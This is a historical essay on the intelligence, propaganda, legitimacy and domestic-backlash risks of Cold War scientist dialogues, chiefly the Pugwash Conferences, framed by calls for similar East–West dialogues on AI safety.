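# Intelligence and influence risks in scientist dialogues between rival states, from Pugwash to AI safety

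## What are scientist dialogues between rival states, and what can go wrong in them?

In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including seven Americans and three Soviets, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. In a letter to her father that week (*Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*), the meeting's hostess, Anne Eaton, described a first gathering "full of silent strangers". Vladimir Pavlichenko whispered translations to the Soviet scientists and liked to show people snapshots of his wife and two small children. He was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service, according to the historian Fabian Lüscher's chapter on the early Soviet group in Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*.

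The Nova Scotia meeting was a scientist dialogue, which is a meeting or series of meetings where scientists from rival states discuss a shared danger without negotiating for their governments. Scientists have held these dialogues about nuclear weapons since the 1950s. They later began holding them about biological weapons, and now hold them about artificial intelligence.

Diplomats classify contacts between rivals by who takes part. Track I talks are official negotiations between governments. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines the officials' role in them as unofficial. In 2013, USIP took a track 1.5 delegation to Beijing that included a former national security adviser, a former head of the US Navy, and serving officials from the Pentagon and the State Department. Track II talks involve only private experts. Talks can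 move from one track to another. NTI's *Risky Business* gives the example of the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of track II discussions that became track I negotiations.

The label "track II" fits Pugwash badly, although it is the usual one. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) cites a scholar who doubted in 1971 that Pugwash was always non-governmental, because the communist countries sent official delegations. At the 1960 Moscow conference, the Soviet group included the chairman of the state committee on atomic energy. The same meeting can be track II for one side and close to track 1.5 for the other.

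### Pugwash, and the wish for another one

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a warning about the hydrogen bomb that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. The manifesto called on scientists to meet and look for ways to avert the danger, and Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from the village of Pugwash, offered to pay. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (2001) recalled that he and the other organisers expected to hold only one meeting and thought it would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants set up a committee to arrange more conferences. By convention, participants came in a personal capacity, talked in private, and usually published a joint statement. The annual conference drew 223 people from 47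 countries by 1977. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

People who worry about AI have started to want dialogues like Pugwash. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023, as the new Pugwash. He argues that an AI system that escapes human control, or that somebody misuses on a large scale, could harm every country, while companies and governments have strong reasons to hurry. He therefore looks to the scientists who know the technology from the inside and who, he thinks, can speak with an authority that the people deploying it lack.

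Much depends on that last step, which is also the weakest. Gardels calls the scientists "disinterested", but one of those he names is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese technology company, and Gardels himself co-founded the institute that hosted the dialogue's 2024 meeting in Venice. He also credits Pugwash with influence on five major arms agreements. If he is right, the case for copying Pugwash is strong, but a dialogue modelled on it might also repeat its faults.

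### Four harms

Complaints about scientist dialogues tend to run together several things that can go wrong separately.

A government can use a meeting to collect intelligence, which is information gathered for a state. At a conference, this often means elicitation, or drawing people out in ordinary conversation. About five weeks after the first Pugwash meeting, Szilard drafted an account, *Leo Szilard*, that dwelt on the informal discussions, in which a man would listen and then answer with a frown or a smile. Diplomats rarely get such candid reactions, and an intelligence officer sitting nearby would want to see them too.

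The more serious form of this harm is capability leakage, the passing of knowledge that helps a rival, or everyone, build more powerful weapons or AI systems. Much intelligence collection involves no leakage. For example, a report on which American physicists dislike their government's test programme doesn't help anyone build a bomb. Knowledge can also leak without a spy. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, Rotblat analysed the fallout and published his deduction that the bomb had three stages, which the US authorities were trying to conceal. He was concerned about radiation, and no conference was involved, but the fact that explained the danger also revealed part of the bomb's design.

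States use propaganda and influence to spread ideas abroad, whereas they use intelligence to gather information. A state tries to change what people abroad believe or what their governments do, and when it does so covertly or in disguise, the effort is called an influence operation (the Soviet term was "active measures"). For example, the Soviet delegates to the second Pugwash conference, in 1958, carried twelve pages of written instructions from home on what to present as their own proposals.

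False legitimacy is the undeserved credibility that a claim, policy or institution gains from scientists' association with it. It is easy to confuse with propaganda, but it doesn't require persuading anyone at the meeting. In June 1957 the Soviet government proposed a halt to nuclear tests without inspections, and in July the Pugwash scientists met in Nova Scotia. In August, 198 Soviet scientists signed a statement that backed the proposal and cited the meeting with approval. According to Lüscher, the Soviet press presented party policy as scientifically approved. Even if the meeting's warning about nuclear war was entirely correct, it lent credibility to a different claim, that a test ban needed no inspectors.

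The last harm is domestic backlash, in which participants lose credibility at home without the rival state doing anything. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report that portrayed the American participants in Pugwash as unwitting dupes of the Soviets. The organisers had feared this kind of accusation from the start. McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference* notes that they had to handle the 1957 meeting deftly to avoid being smeared as pro-communist. An accusation like Dodd's does damage whether or not it is true, because scientists whose own government no longer listens to them have little to offer the other side. Paul Rubinson, who covers the American side of Pugwash in the volume by Kraft and Sachse, regards access to policymakers as the whole reason for Pugwash's existence.

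The distinctions matter because a remedy for one risk can fail to address another or make it worse. Publishing nothing gives propagandists less to quote, but it does not prevent elicitation, and the secrecy may worsen suspicion at home.

### Who answers to whom

Eaton told her father in the letter that no one at the meeting "represents anything but himself", and also that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had chosen the Soviet participants. Both remarks were accurate but incomplete. The invitations went to individuals, but the Academy answered those sent to Soviet scientists.

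Dialogues with a one-party state are structurally asymmetric because its scientists need the party's approval to take part. The Communist Party's leadership approved the Soviet delegation to Pugwash in 1957, and the head of the delegation reported to the Academy when he came home. Soviet scientists who wanted to keep attending had to keep convincing the party that it was worthwhile. An American who irritated Washington might lose influence there but could generally go to the next conference. Linus Pauling, a chemist who picketed and sued his own government over nuclear weapons, attended four of them between 1958 and 1962.

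When a meeting drafts a joint statement, a delegation with instructions bargains as a bloc, unlike a group of individuals. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg complained in 1965 that at one conference the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording". Szilard, by contrast, helped prepare the 1957 statement and then abstained from it. Eaton said Szilard had a reputation for never agreeing with a majority, even on his own proposal.

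Western scientists were more independent of their governments than Soviet scientists were, but only by degree, and the difference describes institutions better than it predicts what any one person will do. Jerome Wiesner, who sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, attended the second Pugwash conference and reported to the committee and the president on his return. By 1965 the State Department sent no official representative, so that it could more easily disown an awkward result, but it "discreetly" briefed the Americans who went. Kraft and colleagues point to the historian John Krige's claim that intelligence gathering played a role in the scientific exchanges around Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. On the Soviet side, Rotblat insisted that the Academy sent some of its best scientists because it wanted them to match the Westerners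 in stature, and that men such as Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm spoke their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy.

It also doesn't settle whether a person is honest. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group in its first years, had belonged to the Communist Party since 1932 and reported at length to its leaders. Lüscher argues that scientists like him were loyal, sometimes uneasily, to both the party and their colleagues abroad. The party and many physicists each had their own reasons for wanting an end to nuclear tests, so a scientist could follow party orders and still say what he believed.

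According to Rotblat, Topchiev's two loyalties seemed to conflict in 1960, when he formally asked the Pugwash committee to send delegates to a world disarmament congress that the Soviet government was planning in Moscow. Rotblat thought the congress was obviously a propaganda exercise and opposed the idea until the committee turned it down. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for blocking the proposal. Rotblat took this as a sign that Topchiev cared about keeping the channel between East and West credible. He may well have been right, but he was writing some forty years later, and a credible Pugwash was also useful to Moscow, so a delegate skilfully serving his government might have thanked him too. Nobody there could have known which explanation was correct. Colleagues can, however, check a delegate's claims, whose truth doesn't depend on whether he is sincere or under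 orders.

### What would have happened anyway

Even when their scientists don't meet, rival states spy on each other, broadcast to each other's citizens and negotiate. So something good or bad happening at a meeting, or soon after, is only weak evidence that the meeting made a difference. Judging a meeting's harms and benefits means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

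The Soviet campaign of August 1957 promoted an uninspected halt that Moscow had proposed the month before the scientists met. Moscow would surely have kept promoting it without Pugwash, but Pugwash gave it an international group of eminent scientists to cite. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, evidently valued this, since he urged the party leadership to exploit the scientists' movement on the ground that their "authoritative opinion" swayed the public. Still, Pugwash's contribution was much smaller than the campaign as a whole. Similarly, Pavlichenko's presence did harm to the extent that he learned things Moscow could not have read in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* or got from its other sources.

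Claims about the benefits of these dialogues also need scrutiny. Soviet and Western scientists had met before the 1957 Pugwash meeting, which Rotblat called the first at which eminent scientists from East and West discussed such sensitive questions. Four members of the Soviet Academy came to London in August 1955 to discuss the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and Soviet and Western scientists met again that month at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Pugwash therefore did not start this contact, though it has a better claim to have made it regular and private. By Eaton's account, the London meeting was small, had more non-scientists than scientists, and led to little at the time.

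The test is hard to apply. Kraft and colleagues note that many of the relevant records remain classified and that the effects of an informal channel are difficult to trace. They find that Soviet-bloc attempts to sway debates on peace and arms control are well documented, but that the effect of those attempts on policy is far from clear. The surviving papers are also slanted. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the participants officially described a "cordial and constructive" atmosphere, while the Soviet delegation reported internally that the Americans had picked quarrels from the beginning. The Soviet delegates needed to show the party that they had defended its line, or they might not have gone again, so their reports probably exaggerate how hard they pushed. Western founders had their life's work to defend when they wrote their memoirs. The strongest evidence comes from cases where someone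 can name a decision, a piece of knowledge or a public claim that would have been missing if the scientists had stayed at home.

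## How did governments on both sides use Pugwash?

The Soviet government's use of Pugwash is easier to trace than that of Western governments. Soviet delegates needed permission to attend, received instructions before they left and wrote reports when they came home. Many of these documents survive in the archive of the Academy of Sciences. Lüscher used them for his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, along with a published collection of decisions by the Communist Party's Central Committee. Western governments put less in writing. The evidence that they tried to steer the conferences comes mostly from letters between officials and scientists who were annoyed with each other.

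### Who got to go

Soviet party leaders took an interest in the manifesto that led to Pugwash. In April 1955 Russell sent a draft of it to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the only Soviet scientist on his list. With the party leadership's approval, Skobeltsyn sent a cautiously friendly reply asking for a meeting to edit the final text. Russell published the manifesto without holding the meeting, and no Soviet scientist signed it.

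Two years later Russell invited Peter Kapitza and Nikolai Nuzhdin to Nova Scotia. The Soviet authorities kept both at home and sent Topchiev, Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Alexander Kuzin, as the Czech historian Doubravka Olšáková recounts in the same volume. But Kapitza joined the Soviet delegation in 1960, when the conference met in Moscow. Rotblat's remark that the Academy sent men as independent as Kapitza fits the later meetings better than the first.

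Pavlichenko was the fourth member of the 1957 delegation, officially as Topchiev's translator and aide. Lüscher identifies him as a KGB man, relying on two earlier historians rather than KGB files, and quotes none of the reports he presumably filed. Without them, it is impossible to tell what he learned or whether it mattered. He returned for the second conference, and between 1960 and 1967 he and a co-author wrote three Russian books about Pugwash, the first under a title that means "Pugwash is peace". The books explained to Soviet readers what the Pugwash scientists stood for.

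Theodor Němec, a better documented agent, worked in Prague, where he helped found the Czechoslovak Pugwash committee and served as its secretary. In 1967 he became his country's representative at a new peace research institute in Stockholm, and he rose to vice-director there in the 1980s. Olšáková, who cites his file in the state police archive, describes him as a long-term agent of both Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence. A committee's secretary sees its letters and guest lists, which may be more useful to an intelligence service than attending the conference.

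Moscow also chose other countries' delegates. In July 1960 František Šorm, the president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, decided to ignore Russell's invitation to the Moscow conference. Soviet officials appealed to the Czechoslovak party leadership, got his decision reversed, and then dictated which scientists should travel.

Gordon Barrett shows in his chapter on China that Chinese officials likewise picked, prepared and debriefed their own delegate, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan. Some months before the Moscow conference, they had concluded that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash and that China could not influence it as easily as other international bodies. They still sent Zhou to Moscow to keep up the appearance of unity with the Soviet Union, but China then stayed away for twenty-five years. Zhou endorsed the withdrawal, though Barrett doubts that this was his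 own view. China exploded its first atomic bomb in the fourth year of that absence, when even a delegate under government instructions would have been much more useful to the other scientists than none.

### Five weeks in 1957

The best documented case of a government using a scientists' meeting for propaganda began on 2 August, three weeks after the first Pugwash conference closed. The Soviet Central Committee took up Gromyko's suggestion that the party exploit the scientists' movement. It ordered wide press coverage of Pugwash and a large conference in the Soviet Union against nuclear weapons, which the Soviet participants in Pugwash were to advertise to their new Western contacts.

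The Academy's copy of the statement that 198 scientists would sign is dated 3 August. Topchiev presented his report on Nova Scotia to the Presidium, the Academy's governing board, on 9 August. The newspapers printed the statement on 13 and 14 August, and two days later Topchiev in *Pravda* and Skobeltsyn in *Izvestiia* published almost identical articles on the danger of atomic war. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars filled the House of Unions in Moscow, where the Nobel chemist Nikolai Semenov said Soviet scientists were happy that their government saw atomic weapons exactly as they did. Their resolution also drew attention to the successful Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles that summer, so the call for peace also served as a reminder of Soviet strength.

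If the dates are right, somebody had drafted the scientists' statement praising the meeting about a week before Topchiev, the head of the delegation, formally reported on it. He may well have briefed people informally by then. Even so, the campaign depended only on the Western scientists having come to Nova Scotia, not on anything they said there.

Some of those Westerners read the Soviet papers and were encouraged. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Russian-born biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and organised the American side of Pugwash, published an optimistic summary of the Soviet press reaction there that November. He had some reason for optimism, since Topchiev had argued in *Pravda* that scientists understood the consequences of atomic war better than anybody else, a claim that spoke for his profession as well as serving the party. But Rabinowitch presumably did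 not know that the Central Committee had ordered the coverage, so he could easily have mistaken an official press campaign for a change in Soviet attitudes.

### Instructions for the delegates

Before a conference, the Academy's Presidium gave the Soviet delegation written directives on what to argue and what to aim for. Soviet delegates to ordinary scientific congresses got them too. For the second Pugwash conference, held at the Canadian resort of Lac Beauport in spring 1958, the Presidium defined the main task as mobilising scientists to fight for a ban on atomic and hydrogen weapons and an end to tests. It wanted the delegates to open with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched the previous October, and to say that mankind had to choose between peaceful coexistence and thermonuclear war. It also expected them to maintain that civil reactors and stocks of nuclear fuel posed no danger to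 health.

The third conference met that September at Kitzbühel in Austria, two months after American troops had landed in Lebanon. This time the Presidium wanted the participants to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East, and it told its delegates to use the meeting for "propaganda of the achievements of Soviet science and technics". It instructed its delegates to the 1959 conference at Baden, near Vienna, to insist on a permanent and total end to nuclear tests and to rebut American and British objections about weak controls and about explosions underground or at high altitude.

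The instruction about reactors was more likely to mislead other scientists than the one about Lebanon. Nobody at Kitzbühel would have mistaken an attack on American foreign policy for a scientific finding. But if a Soviet biophysicist had called civil reactors harmless, his colleagues would have had good reason to take this as his expert opinion, although Soviet research on low doses of radiation had barely begun in 1958. Whether inspectors could detect an underground test was also a technical question, and the Presidium had decided the answer before its delegates discussed the evidence.

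It is hard to tell how well the directives worked. At Baden they seem to have contributed to a row. Rotblat remembered "very heated" discussions, with Americans and Soviets accusing each other over the deadlocked test-ban talks in Geneva. The participants at Kitzbühel agreed on the Vienna Declaration, a statement on the dangers of nuclear war and the duties of scientists, and presented it to an audience of 10,000. Topchiev told the Academy that the Soviet point of view had prevailed in the declaration against forceful opposition. He was probably overstating the Soviet success, since the declaration grew out of a text that Rabinowitch had drafted, according to Rubinson. Ten days after the scientists' press conference in Vienna, Khrushchev called off the pause in Soviet testing that he had announced in March. The Americans and the British had gone on testing all summer, and all three governments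 stopped in November.

### What went back to Moscow

Topchiev's reports home followed a pattern. After Nova Scotia, he told the Academy that Soviets and Americans had disagreed fiercely about politics, without giving details, which assured his superiors that he had conceded nothing. He then stressed that scientists of different convictions could find a "common language" on the vital interests of mankind, which gave his superiors a reason to let him go again.

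At Kitzbühel, Topchiev read out a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took it as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated the government's position. Topchiev reported to the Academy that his delegation had persuaded them otherwise, and had even convinced them that the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. No Western account confirms that he changed anybody's mind. The claim was still a clever one to make to the Academy, because it hinted that scientists ought to influence the government as well as be influenced by it.

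Proposals made at Pugwash meetings sometimes reached the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport, a Canadian resort, the Hungarian-born American Szilard suggested that ten or fifteen American and Soviet scientists should meet unofficially to talk about disarmament. Topchiev took the idea home and won over Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister in charge of it. Within a few months, in June 1958, the three men put the proposal to Khrushchev with a memorandum on subjects from troop reductions to foreign trade, in which they wrote that the world had split in two like an atom. The party leadership agreed on 17 June, but the meeting did not take place that year.

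In 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev, through Topchiev, a paper in which he argued that the two sides could live with nuclear weapons if each could threaten the other's cities. The Soviet Union officially wanted complete disarmament. Topchiev passed the paper to the Central Committee in October with a scathing summary, calling it an appeal to legalise nuclear weapons and draw up "a cynical price list of cities". He advised against printing it, explaining that the Soviet press would have to attack it and that this would not help relations with a member of the Pugwash movement.

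Lüscher sees this as limited freedom of action, which seems fair if the emphasis is on "limited". None of his examples shows a Soviet delegate openly departing from his instructions. Topchiev could choose what to pass on and what advice to attach, and by condemning Szilard's argument he protected both himself and the connection. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist who attended Pugwash conferences, thought that Soviet delegates always represented their government. He considered this an advantage because talking to them was close to talking to Moscow. A Soviet scientist who ignored the party would have spoken more candidly but been much less useful for carrying messages.

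The Czechoslovaks pushed harder against official limits. After they hosted the 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary, their delegation proposed a peace institute for Eastern Europe. They also hoped to bring three Harvard professors, including Henry Kissinger, to Prague in May 1965 to discuss international relations. The party's Central Committee took no interest in the institute and stopped the visit. Ivan Málek, the microbiologist who led much of this work, lost his academic career after the Soviet invasion of 1968 because of his part in the political reforms that the invasion crushed.

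### The Moscow conference of 1960

In October 1959 Topchiev recommended to the Central Committee that the Soviet Union host a conference, calling it "politically advantageous for us". The organisers planned it for April 1960, then for September, and opened it on 27 November, after the American presidential election. Rotblat gave the election as the main reason for the delay. An American scientist who flew to Moscow during the campaign would have been an easy target for anyone looking for communist sympathisers.

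After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, Topchiev used his Pugwash contacts to protest. He wrote to Rabinowitch to criticise the flight and sent copies to the other members of the Continuing Committee, which ran the conferences, encouraging them to speak out against American policy. Rabinowitch sent a friendly reply without adopting the Soviet version of events. He wrote that he and his colleagues were very unhappy about the setback in relations, which he described as the result of the shooting down of the plane, not of its flight.

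The Soviet hosts of the 1960 Moscow conference wanted to influence their foreign guests. According to *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза* (Petrova 2025), a study of the meeting as Soviet cultural diplomacy, they regarded the visiting scientists as opinion leaders who would see the country's peaceful intentions for themselves and tell people at home. The Academy fielded its largest delegation so far, including the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. *Izvestiia* reported the opening on its front page, but Petrova found that coverage in the central press was modest overall, and much of it concerned Eaton's arrival and Pugwash's approval of Soviet successes in space. This was a much smaller effort than the campaign of 1957, which makes sense if the foreign scientists were now the main audience.

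The Americans also benefited. Szilard's unofficial meeting finally took place right after the conference and became the first session of a Soviet-American study group on disarmament. Wiesner, who was about to become President Kennedy's science adviser, reported directly to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. Many years later he wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to his efforts to get one.

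In September 1961, nine months after the conference, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. When the Senate held hearings on the test ban treaty in 1963, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow while planning tests all along. The timing gives the accusation some force, and Olšáková also argues that Soviet support for Western peace initiatives in 1960 and 1961 must be read in light of the coming tests. But the scientists may not have known of any such plans, or there may not yet have been firm plans. Wiesner's reading of Soviet intentions was of limited value because it came from people who did not decide them.

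### Washington and London

Western governments had no Central Committee to choose delegates, but they could give scientists a hearing, which the scientists badly wanted. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House because it made them more credible to the foreigners they met. The State Department could also restrict contacts, and in the early 1960s it barred members of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

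Before a conference at Dubrovnik in September 1963, the British Foreign Office asked who the American delegates were and whether Washington planned to plant official views in the meeting. The embassy replied that the Americans were "very relaxed", though they hoped the scientists would drop disarmament in favour of harmless subjects such as Third World development. The exchange shows that British diplomats regarded planting official views as normal business, though it doesn't prove that either government did so. The Academy's Presidium had done this kind of thing at Lac Beauport, where Soviet delegates presented their government's proposals as their own.

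Relations between Pugwash and Washington soured in 1964. After the Karlovy Vary conference, the Continuing Committee announced that one of the working groups had unanimously opposed the multilateral force, an American plan for nuclear forces shared among NATO members. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador for Soviet affairs, wrote to Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who led the American group, that the conference had given "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld answered that access to the best minds of Eastern Europe was worth some small propaganda advantage for the Soviets. His colleague Bentley Glass, a biologist, denied that the Russians had tricked anybody and said that the State Department overestimated support for the plan among Americans. Both replies were reasonable, but they were unlikely to impress an official whose job was to defend the plan.

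The pressure had some effect. After the next conference, in Venice in April 1965, Feld confided to Rabinowitch that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because he felt that many people in Washington regarded the meeting as a test. This is the clearest case in Rubinson's chapter of a Western government changing how a delegate behaved. Feld had received no directive, and was responding only to Thompson's complaints and his own wish to keep Washington receptive. Thompson still objected that the Venice statements criticised the United States too much and the Soviet Union not at all, and warned that the government would probably lose sympathy for such meetings.

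The White House had already become less willing to endorse Pugwash publicly. Kennedy had sent the conferences messages of greeting, and President Johnson sent one to the meeting in India in January 1964. When Wiesner and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty asked for another that September, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told them that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of repeated blessings. A State Department official had warned Bundy that a greeting might hurt the president in an election year. Rubinson finds little sign that anyone in Congress planned to attack Johnson over a greeting, but Johnson dreaded Senator Dodd and once said that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd called him soft on communism.

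American officials also found Pugwash useful. Weinberg complained about Russian drafting, but he urged Feld to keep the State Department interested because he thought the meetings were most useful as informal sounding boards for ideas the department was discussing but had not adopted. Diplomats could take up an idea if the Soviets liked it, or dismiss it as a professor's own view if they didn't.

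There is much less evidence about the CIA. In February 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had secretly funded many student, academic and other organisations, and the American Pugwash group, somewhat alarmed, checked its accounts. Feld concluded that the foundations the CIA had used as cover were among those that had refused to fund Pugwash, and joked that the agency must have found the group "either too unreliable or too ineffectual". Rabinowitch was less certain about $3,500 that might have come from one of these foundations, perhaps before it began to pass on CIA money. Another member recalled that the group had once rejected a participant who was reportedly living entirely on CIA funds. Linus Pauling claimed that Pugwash had received $100,000 from the agency in 1961, but offered no evidence.

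Rubinson reports no CIA operation inside Pugwash and no record of the agency debriefing a participant. But he works mainly from the scientists' papers, and a scientist who had talked to the CIA might not have written to Feld about it. He does document scientists giving the government information voluntarily and fairly openly. Wiesner reported to the president's advisers and the State Department, and Feld sent the department papers from the conferences. The American government could learn a good deal about Pugwash from this material alone.

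### Eaton, money and closed doors

Cyrus Eaton had paid for the first conference, but by 1960 his friendships had made him a liability. He hosted Khrushchev in 1959 and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in July 1960. The memoirs of Aleksandr Shveitser, a Soviet interpreter at many of the conferences, suggest that Soviet leaders never took Eaton's offers to mediate very seriously but valued having a friendly capitalist for propaganda. In September 1960 an American news agency reported that Eaton would sponsor the Moscow conference. Rabinowitch and two colleagues wrote to newspapers and magazines to play down his role, and the American group soon decided to stop taking his money.

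The decision was sensible but expensive. In June 1963 Feld wrote that the group had practically no funds. He and his colleagues approached about thirty foundations that year, and he listed fifteen of them as "flops". The Ford Foundation became a substantial supporter in 1965 and 1966, but it had political preferences too. According to Rabinowitch, its representatives said in 1960 that the American group would need more "reliable" leaders, such as Doty, if it wanted money for its next conference. The group kept Rabinowitch, and Ford funded it anyway. Officials in Beijing cited the treatment of Eaton as proof that American reactionaries had taken over Pugwash. By 1967 the fundraisers were asking Eaton for $10,000 again.

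Eaton also disliked holding the conferences in private. Participants kept reporters out of the discussions so that they could speak freely, but they could tell their governments what they had learned. In a 1966 letter, Eaton complained that militant anti-communists had clamped down on publicity, on the pretence that great scientists would not talk frankly if newspapers reported them.

He was probably wrong about the motive. Feld and his colleagues wanted to influence governments, and publicity mostly brought them trouble. But the rule had a weakness. It kept out journalists but not officials, so Americans could be sure their remarks would not appear in the *New York Times*, but those remarks might still end up in the Soviet Academy's files. After the Moscow conference, the Soviet delegation's report to its superiors named Doty as one of the Americans who had repeatedly provoked disputes.

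### Was Pugwash a front?

In a 1961 report, Senator Dodd's staff stopped just short of calling Pugwash a front organisation, meaning a body that passes for independent while a party or a state runs it. They wrote that communist scientists came to the conferences as captives of a political dogma and hoped to exploit them for "Soviet imperialism", and that scientists from the free world had not been able to compete. Their sources were poor; Rubinson notes that they relied on favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. Though they had no means of proving it, they were right to suspect the Soviet delegates, who did carry instructions.

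The accusation persisted after Dodd's death. In 1980 the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives received a report that Soviet delegates used Pugwash to promote Soviet propaganda. Rotblat later replied that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such. The archives support the report's claim about propaganda and suggest that Rotblat's division was too simple. The Presidium addressed its directives to the whole delegation. Topchiev would have belonged in both of Rotblat's groups, since he was a loyal party man as well as a professor of organic chemistry and, by Rotblat's own account, a valued colleague.

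The charge that Pugwash was a Soviet front fails because Moscow did not secretly run it. Moscow already had a front in the World Peace Council, founded in 1950, with a strict hierarchy of national committees under Soviet control. Olšáková argues that Soviet leaders turned to Pugwash around 1960 partly because the council was in crisis, and that Pugwash differed from it in being a small, elite network that Westerners had created and Moscow did not control. The Soviet government had complete or almost complete control of the Pugwash groups in its own bloc, but it could not stop American delegates from arguing with it in Moscow.

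The small Soviet contribution to Pugwash's finances also suggests that the Soviet Union was not secretly running it. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Academy gave the London office $3,000 in Western currency and a credit of 5,000 roubles, most of which, Feld noted, the office could not use. The Americans sent $3,900 in 1964 and thought it shamefully little.

The critics had a better case about Pugwash's public statements. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, wrote to Rabinowitch in December 1967 about a "one-sided" statement from that year's conference in Sweden. He recognised that the American participants thought of it as a piece of "bacon" for the Soviets to bring home. If he read them correctly, the Americans knowingly accepted a text that Moscow could quote in exchange for Soviet attendance, and they considered the exchange fair. Some of the criticism of American policy needed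 no Soviet prompting, since many Western scientists opposed the Vietnam War. In a 1968 Pugwash report, Doty told the Americans to end that war and the Soviets to get out of Czechoslovakia.

In September 1967, Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell University, warned the American group that Pugwash would lose "all of its value to everybody" if people came to see it only as a communist front. He suggested raising the problem frankly with the Soviets before the next conference and keeping the polemics to one plenary session, away from the working groups where the useful discussion took place. It is unclear whether anybody tried either suggestion.

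## Did Pugwash and related contacts reduce nuclear danger?

In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report on the movement's first fifteen years for the Presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six international agreements, including the 1963 test ban and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the superpowers had signed that May. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista reproduces the list in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), but he and his colleagues point out that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued state support for Pugwash, so he had good reason to overstate its influence.

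Historians who credit Pugwash with results usually cite the test ban and the ABM Treaty. In both cases they can show that scientists discussed an idea and that leaders heard it, but it is much harder to show that the leaders would have acted differently had they not heard it.

### Black boxes and the 1963 test ban

From far away, the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test can look like those from an earthquake. In test ban negotiations, the United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would spy. Scientists couldn't settle the matter. At the official technical talks of 1959, American and Soviet experts interpreted the same kind of data along national lines, with the Americans stressing the limits of monitoring, according to an article in Physics Today.

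At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing a large network of sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". An international authority would check the boxes periodically and analyse their records, according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. The West would get measurements from inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow would not have to house foreign observers. American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to manned ones.

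The proposal for automatic stations reached both leaders within three weeks. On 28 September Khrushchev (1962) wrote privately to Kennedy about the stations, crediting the idea to two British scientists at the conference, Edward Bullard and William Penney. In a White House recording from the next day, transcribed by the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, Kennedy brings up Pugwash while his advisers wonder whether Khrushchev has made such an offer before. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the scientists' suggestions "interesting" but wanted many more than two or three stations, and some inspections as well.

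By December Khrushchev was describing the black boxes as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves, and that "none were seismologists". In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, his negotiator, Arthur Dean (1963), recalled telling the Soviets much the same. Khrushchev's attempt to turn three private signatures into an American commitment was a small case of false legitimacy, and it failed because Kennedy could reject the claim.

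Kennedy also objected on technical grounds to the three sites Khrushchev had offered, which lay outside the most earthquake-prone areas. Stations there would help detect tremors but would be less useful for identifying which ones were earthquakes. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites.

Even well-placed black boxes would have left some earthquakes unidentified. FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reported evidence to Congress that about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 occurred in the Soviet Union each year. Stations outside the country could definitely identify 20 of them and find signs of an earthquake in another 75, which left 75 unexplained. Estimates of how much the boxes would improve identification ranged from 15 to 60 per cent. The British government had told Parliament in December 1962 that the boxes could help but could not replace inspections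 (Hansard (1962)).

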